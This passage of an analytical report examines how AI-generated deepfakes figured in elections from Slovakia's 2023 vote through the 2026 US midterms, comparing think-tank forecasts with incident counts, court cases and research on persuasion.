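Robert Fico's party Smer, which had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, won with 22.94% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 17.95%, The Slovak Spectator reported. Two exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia first, so the result looked like a sudden reversal, and some commentators asked whether this was the first election swung by deepfakes. The exit polls are poor evidence for that, because they survey people who have just voted and should also have picked up any shift against Šimečka caused by the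 clip. A better explanation, from De Nadal and Jančárik's *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), is that distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters. Fico had also appeared to be the favorite before the election, according to the National Democratic Institute's *Slovakia's September 2023 Election*, although many voters were undecided.

De Nadal and Jančárik argue that the focus on one clip hides the conditions that helped Fico. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, more than half believed false stories about election manipulation, and pro-Russian outlets had been operating for over a decade. They don't conclude that the clip was harmless, noting that encrypted apps hide its real reach and that well-known politicians lent it their authority by sharing it.

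By contrast, *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the recording played a key part in galvanizing disenchanted voters, but it describes its analysis as speculative and hypothetical. To create a five-point gap by itself, the clip would have had to move about one voter in 40 directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. That is possible in a country with so little trust, but nobody has shown that it happened. Ondřej Kundra's article in The Dial ran under a subtitle claiming that the fake "swung" the election, although Kundra acknowledged that there was no definitive way to measure the effect.

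### New Hampshire, January 2024

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people received a call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. The voice dismissed Republican tactics as "a bunch of malarkey" and told Democrats to save their vote for November, falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both elections. The call displayed the number of a prominent local Democrat. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned it. According to the *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (Starks, 2024), he needed only an acquaintance's help, publicly available software and $150.

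The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, counted nearly 10,000 calls. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire said in its *Order* (2024) that there might have been significantly more. The Munich Security Conference put the number of voters at up to 25,000.

In its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which bans callers from displaying a false number to defraud or cause harm. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In the criminal case, Kramer admitted to making the calls and told jurors that he had meant them as a warning about AI, and in June 2025 the jury acquitted him of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, as reported in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls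 found not guilty* (2025).

The League of Women Voters and three voters also sued Kramer. Because he never responded, the court accepted the plaintiffs' factual claims as true without a trial. In the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge recommended $7,500 for each voter. The judge added $500 under federal telephone law to $2,000 under state election law and tripled the sum because Kramer had acted knowingly. The court entered judgment in November 2025 and barred him from running similar schemes. He has refused to pay the voters or the FCC, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025).

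Most of this law has little to do with AI. It covers false caller ID, prerecorded calls made without consent, and political messages that don't identify their sponsor. A recording of a human impressionist could have broken the same rules. Regulators were able to fine Kramer without a new deepfake statute, but so far he has not paid.

There is no good measure of how many people stayed home. The three voters who sued all recognized the fake and voted, but people who join a lawsuit over a robocall are unlikely to be typical. Fortune (2024) reported that Kramer denied suppressing turnout and pointed out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. But Biden could have won easily even if the call kept some voters home. To measure its effect, a researcher would have to compare turnout among people who received the call with turnout among similar people who did not.

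### Taiwan, January 2024

Before Taiwan's presidential election, AI-generated videos promoted hoaxes about the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen, including a "secret history". According to the Munich Security Conference, Microsoft traced the operation to China and said it was the first time the company had confirmed a state's use of AI-generated material to influence a foreign election. Nobody has proved that the Slovak clip came from a foreign government, so the Taiwanese case is better evidence for ASD's central worry about authoritarian states.

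Another fake showed Rob Wittman, a US congressman, promising Taiwan stronger American military support if voters chose the governing party's candidates. A separate story in Fortune (2024) reported that Wittman blamed the Chinese Communist Party, and that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman declined to comment on fake videos and said China opposed interference in other countries' affairs. The attribution is weaker here because it rests on Wittman's accusation. The message would also be strange for Beijing to spread, because it appears to favor a party that Beijing opposes. It might have been meant to make that party look like an American client.

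Fact-checkers and others quickly exposed the Taiwanese fakes, and Lai Ching-te, the governing party's candidate, won the presidency. If the operation aimed to defeat him, it failed, but the result can't show whether he lost some votes because of it.

### Open use in Pakistan and Indonesia

Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, was in prison during the February 2024 election. He used a clone of his voice to spread his message and support his party's candidates, according to GZERO Media (2024). Indonesia's defense minister, Prabowo Subianto, had a notorious past and campaigned for president with a friendly, chubby-cheeked AI avatar of himself.

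Khan wanted people to hear the message, and no one could mistake a cartoon for film of Prabowo, so neither case was a deepfake that put words in a victim's mouth. Both can still qualify for the map because GMF includes AI-generated audio and images that a candidate or party creates or spreads. The Munich Security Conference found similar uses across Pakistan, Indonesia and India, where campaigns used AI to have candidates speak languages they didn't know or to recreate dead politicians, mostly without trying to deceive voters.

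Such material can still mislead, though more mildly. A cloned voice speaking fluent Tamil may suggest a familiarity with Tamil speakers that the candidate doesn't have, and a cute avatar can draw attention away from a politician's record. Prabowo won, but he was also a well-known minister on his third run for president, so his victory doesn't show how much the avatar helped. An entry for the avatar would count the same in GMF's total as the fake Slovak recording, and GMF's summary doesn't give the number of each kind among the 133 entries.

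## How the feared impact compared with the actual impact

GMF's map showed that people were making election deepfakes, but not whether the deepfakes affected elections. ASD and GMF covered election interference three more times in the last months of 2024, giving AI less space each time.

### ASD's later assessments

Vassilis Ntousas, who managed ASD's work on Europe, and David Salvo gave the most alarmed account in *Democracy in the Crosshairs* (2024), which listed new technologies among five trends driving foreign interference. They wrote that deepfakes in countries such as Argentina, Slovakia and Bangladesh were "considerably raising the systemic risks" of manipulation. They argued mainly that AI made manipulation cheaper. Russian-linked bot networks could use language models to post constantly about any event, from the health of the British royal family to a terrorist attack in Moscow,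 and ordinary citizens now had the same tools. They thought efforts to combat this misuse had not kept pace.

Ntousas and Salvo show that people used AI, but not that it changed anything. In one of their examples, teenagers in a small town in North Macedonia made money in 2016 from hugely popular false stories about Hillary Clinton and other subjects, using basic tools and no AI. This means the difficulty of producing falsehoods was probably not what held election disinformation back.

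Later in October, the German Marshall Fund published a second *What to Watch*, in which seven ASD staff members described what they were watching. Schafer worried most about the days after the vote, especially if the result was extremely close. By some polls, as many as half of Americans believed that elections could be stolen, so people would treat any delay or honest mistake as evidence of fraud. That danger doesn't depend on AI. Only Salvo mentioned deepfakes, and asked mainly whether intelligence agencies would expose them in time and whether the public would believe the agencies. Wilson, who had predicted a "supercharged election" in January, now wrote about people who were successfully answering false claims, with two examples from Pennsylvania. Benedictine nuns in Erie gave interviews to rebut an activist's claim that they didn't live at their monastery, and local officials debunked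 a fake video from Bucks County within three hours.

### The Bucks County video

The video appeared on 24 October 2024, 12 days before the election. It shows a pair of hands opening mail ballots, tearing up those marked for Trump and keeping those marked for Kamala Harris. It resembles the fabricated ballot stuffing that Gorman had described in The Hill, but actors probably made it without AI. Tuquero (2024) reported in *Video doesn't show election worker ripping ballots in a Pennsylvania county*, for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, found no sign of AI and suspected the video was "simply staged". Siwei Lyu knew of no publicly available model that could produce such believable hand movements. Darren Linvill, who studies propaganda at Clemson University, traced the video to a Russian operation called Storm-1516, which often hires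 actors from the immigrant community in St. Petersburg.

US intelligence and security agencies blamed Russia the next day, but the video still drew hundreds of thousands of views on X, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Russia is behind fake video of ballots being destroyed, U.S. officials say* (2024). County officials had recognized the fake from props such as the envelopes, which were glossy, while the county's real ones are matte. That check would work equally well on an AI-generated video, unless its maker copied the envelopes correctly. Lyu's reasoning became outdated sooner because it depended on what video generators could do in 2024.

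After the vote, the German Marshall Fund's *Interference Interrupted* (2024) described an election that "remained secure and ran smoothly" despite Russian, Iranian and Chinese interference. It partly credited the federal government, which had seized 32 web domains from one Russian campaign, debunked fakes as they spread and run a round-the-clock FBI command post from 1 to 9 November. State and local officials had also exposed fakes quickly. The article covers the government's response to foreign states and doesn't discuss AI, so its omission of AI isn't a judgment that the technology was harmless. Gorman, Schafer and GMF do not appear to have published an explicit post-election verdict on AI's role, so outside researchers have had to test their forecasts.

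### Three counts of AI in the 2024 elections

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 cases collected by WIRED. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they judged that 39 involved no intent to deceive, including satire, openly translated speeches and chatbots' wrong answers to honest questions. They estimated that making something similar to each of the others without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. For example, a voice impersonator could have recorded the fake Biden robocall. Kramer spent $150 on the AI version, so using AI can't have saved him much money.

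Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of single items, though, so their estimates are less informative about someone who wants hundreds of versions in several languages. An impersonator may also be a less convincing Biden than a clone. The two had already predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, and they themselves decided which cases were deceptive. They also cite the News Literacy Project, an American education group, which found that "cheap fakes", misleading edits made without AI, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. Another count they cite found that cheap fakes were over 20 times more common than deepfakes in Bangladesh.

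*The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (IPIE, 2025) reached a more negative conclusion. It recorded 215 incidents and classified 69% of them as playing a harmful role in the election. The incidents came from media reports, and IPIE (2025) wrote in a press release that they "were portrayed as" harmful, so the percentage does not measure actual damage. Candidates and parties produced 25% of the incidents and foreign actors 20%, but 46% had no known source, so the foreign share could be anywhere from 20% to 66%.

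| Count | Total | Elections covered | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Marshall Fund | 133 in 30 countries | September 2023 to about October 2024 | Audio, video and images only; a campaign of related fakes counts once |
| Knight First Amendment Institute | 78 worldwide | 2024 | WIRED's list, which also has chatbot errors, AI-written text and scams |
| IPIE | 215 in 40 of 50 countries | 2024 | All reported political uses, including social media posts and voter targeting |

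The GMF team started earlier than the others, but its narrower rules and earlier cutoff lowered its total. IPIE used the broadest definition and covered the whole year, which probably explains most of its higher total. WIRED's low figure is harder to explain because its list includes things that GMF excluded, though Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that the list might have many gaps. Like GMF's tracker, the other two counts depend on reported cases. Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026), in *The good, the bad, and the obscure*, combined two such trackers and sorted the uses into seven kinds, from informing voters to impersonating people. They found some uses good, some bad and some hard to classify.

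### Whether the fakes changed votes

The case that the fears were exaggerated relies largely on older research into persuasion. Simon and Altay (2025) pointed out in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that misinformation has to reach people and then persuade them before it can affect an election, whereas AI mostly makes it easier to produce. Voters' attention is limited, and the people who consume most misinformation tend to look for it and already have plenty to choose from.

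Campaigns struggle to persuade voters even when they can pay to reach them. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments that found campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effects. Removing political ads from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

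This is good evidence against the idea that a clever fake will win over large numbers of voters. It is weaker evidence against ASD's worry about false voting information. A false message that a polling place has closed can keep people from voting without changing their political views, and they only have to believe it for a few hours. A small effect could also decide a very close race, even if the average effect is near zero. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with language models have changed people's opinions in experiments, but the participants were paid to take part, and a campaign would have to persuade voters to start the conversation.

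Recorded Future (2024), which sells intelligence on security threats, disagreed, claiming in September 2024 that deepfakes had already had "tangible impacts on election outcomes". But nobody has shown that a deepfake decided an election. Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* reports that researchers found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated content had directly altered any major result, including that of the US election.

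A better argument for concern is that voters who can't tell fact from fiction will gradually lose trust in elections and institutions. The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* makes this argument, while accepting that the worst cases did not happen in 2024 and that there is no direct, quantifiable effect on results. The argument is plausible, although a study of one election couldn't detect a gradual loss of trust, and many Americans had already stopped trusting elections before convincing deepfakes existed.

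The liar's dividend is easier to measure. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims*, found across several studies that politicians can gain support by falsely calling a real scandal fake. People found these claims less believable when the scandal was on video than when it was reported in writing. That difference may shrink somewhat as people get used to realistic fakes.

The warnings may also have prevented some of the harm they described. Daniel Schiff, a co-author of that research, said in Tuquero's *'Not the AI election'* (2024) that the attention from advocates, government and researchers "did matter". OpenAI and Meta said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of the US candidates. The Munich Security Conference partly credited laws, company rules and campaign norms for AI's negligible impact. According to Michigan Public (2024),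 Sahid SK, a deepfake maker in India, thought fear of legal notices was the only reason there had been so few deepfakes there. The interviews in *Generative Propaganda* (2025) support this, since creators said they made their use of AI obvious or flattering to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations.

The R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III*, however, found no clear sign that unlabeled deepfakes were rarer in US states that restricted them. Missing data makes all of these explanations hard to test. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (2025) attributes much of the uncertainty to poor disclosure in political advertising, because researchers often can't tell which ads used AI.

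### ASD's forecasts against the record

The "wave of automated disinformation" that Gorman predicted did not arrive in 2024. Tuquero found that viral falsehoods about the US election relied mostly on plain text, edited video and pictures taken out of context. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. The figure is self-reported and leaves out anything the fact-checkers never saw. Gorman correctly predicted that AI audio and pictures would appear alongside misleading text, as the tracker shows.

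There is little sign of the automated voter targeting that Gorman warned could "one day" be a danger. About 90% of the incidents IPIE counted involved making content, and Simon and Altay found that AI-driven targeting had limited effects. But reporters notice a public deepfake much more easily than a message sent to one voter, so these sources might miss a lot of targeting.

Well-timed fakes did appear, as the handbook forecast. Besides the cases in Slovakia and New Hampshire, fake videos on US election day used the FBI's name and insignia, and some told people to "vote remotely" because of a terror threat. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that such a fake could change an election's outcome. Schiff told Tuquero there had been no "massive eleventh hour campaign" to mislead voters about polling places. The Bucks County video was also a case of perception hacking, though its makers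 did not need AI.

ASD's most elaborate forecasts were about people using fabricated evidence after the vote. Neither Tuquero's review nor *Interference Interrupted* describes a case of this. However, 2024 was a poor test because Trump, who had contested the 2020 result, won clearly, and Harris conceded the next day. Schafer had been most worried about an extremely close result, and the record might have been very different if Trump had narrowly lost.

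The liar's dividend is the best-confirmed forecast. Trump falsely claimed that AI had generated a picture of a crowd at a Harris rally and a montage of his own gaffes. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported that he had posted offensive comments on a pornography forum. He lost the election, though the excuse may have reassured some of his supporters.

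According to the Brennan Center, large AI-assisted attacks on election systems did not happen. Iranian hackers stole documents from Trump's campaign, and bomb threats from Russian email domains targeted polling places in at least seven states, but neither requires AI. The forecasts that AI would bring floods of records requests and harassment of election workers remain unresolved, partly because people who file requests don't have to disclose that AI wrote them.

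Wilson had expected more foreign attackers with better tools. Russia, Iran and China all ran influence operations, but the US Foreign Malign Influence Center said in September 2024 that AI had not "revolutionized" them. Schafer had predicted in January that AI would almost certainly appear in manipulation campaigns but would not necessarily transform the threat, and the 2024 evidence fits that prediction better than Wilson's.

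### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Some American campaigns used AI against their opponents more openly in 2025. In Virginia, John Reid, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor, debated an AI version of Ghazala Hashmi after she declined to debate him in person. Andrew Cuomo, running for mayor of New York, briefly posted a deepfake ad that used racist stereotypes against Zohran Mamdani. Both targets won, as Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) noted. Their wins are weak evidence that the tactic fails, because candidates who are already behind may be more willing to try it. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, described a larger effort by Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, and called the campaign a turning point in strategy because the party used so much AI-generated content.

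The US midterms of November 2026 brought a much bigger change. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an ad from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee in which a realistic deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, recited to the camera posts he had written years earlier. Another ad, described in eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026), showed a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11".

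The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, searched for ads that used AI through news reports, AI disclaimers and its own monitoring. It had found 33 by May and at least 164 by September, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Greenwood (2026) reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that the total was 220 by mid-October. The Project considered its list an undercount. The list also includes ads that used AI for only part of their material, so the total is not a count of deceptive deepfakes.

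Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The multiple is so large because they spent at most about $62,000 in the 2024 cycle. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026) put all political ad spending for the 2026 cycle at over $7 billion by late October, so AI ads accounted for less than 3% of the total. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the AI ads.

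Several findings from 2024 no longer describe American campaigns well. GMF found that many fakes, especially images, were unconvincing, but the new ads can look like real footage. Some creators had avoided making deceptive fakes for fear of harming their reputations, yet a national party committee has now put its name to a deepfake of an opponent. The difficulty of reaching an audience also matters less to a campaign that can buy airtime. Nobody has repeated Kapoor and Narayanan's review for 2026, and the Talarico ad would be hard to classify because it used a fabricated performance of his real words.

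The research on persuasion has held up better. It may apply more directly to these ads than to the fakes of 2024 because most of the experiments tested paid campaign messages, but they did not test realistic footage of an opponent saying something damaging. Ten days before the vote, Dale Leal (2026) reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the effect of the ads was "yet to be seen", and reliable studies will take time.

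Gorman's proposal for compulsory labels looks more useful now than in 2024, when the makers of the most worrying fakes were anonymous or abroad. The sponsors of the 2026 ads were mostly domestic groups that a regulator could identify. According to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), there was still no federal rule on AI in political ads, and most state laws on political deepfakes required only disclosure. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported in October that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos in one analysis carried no disclosure.
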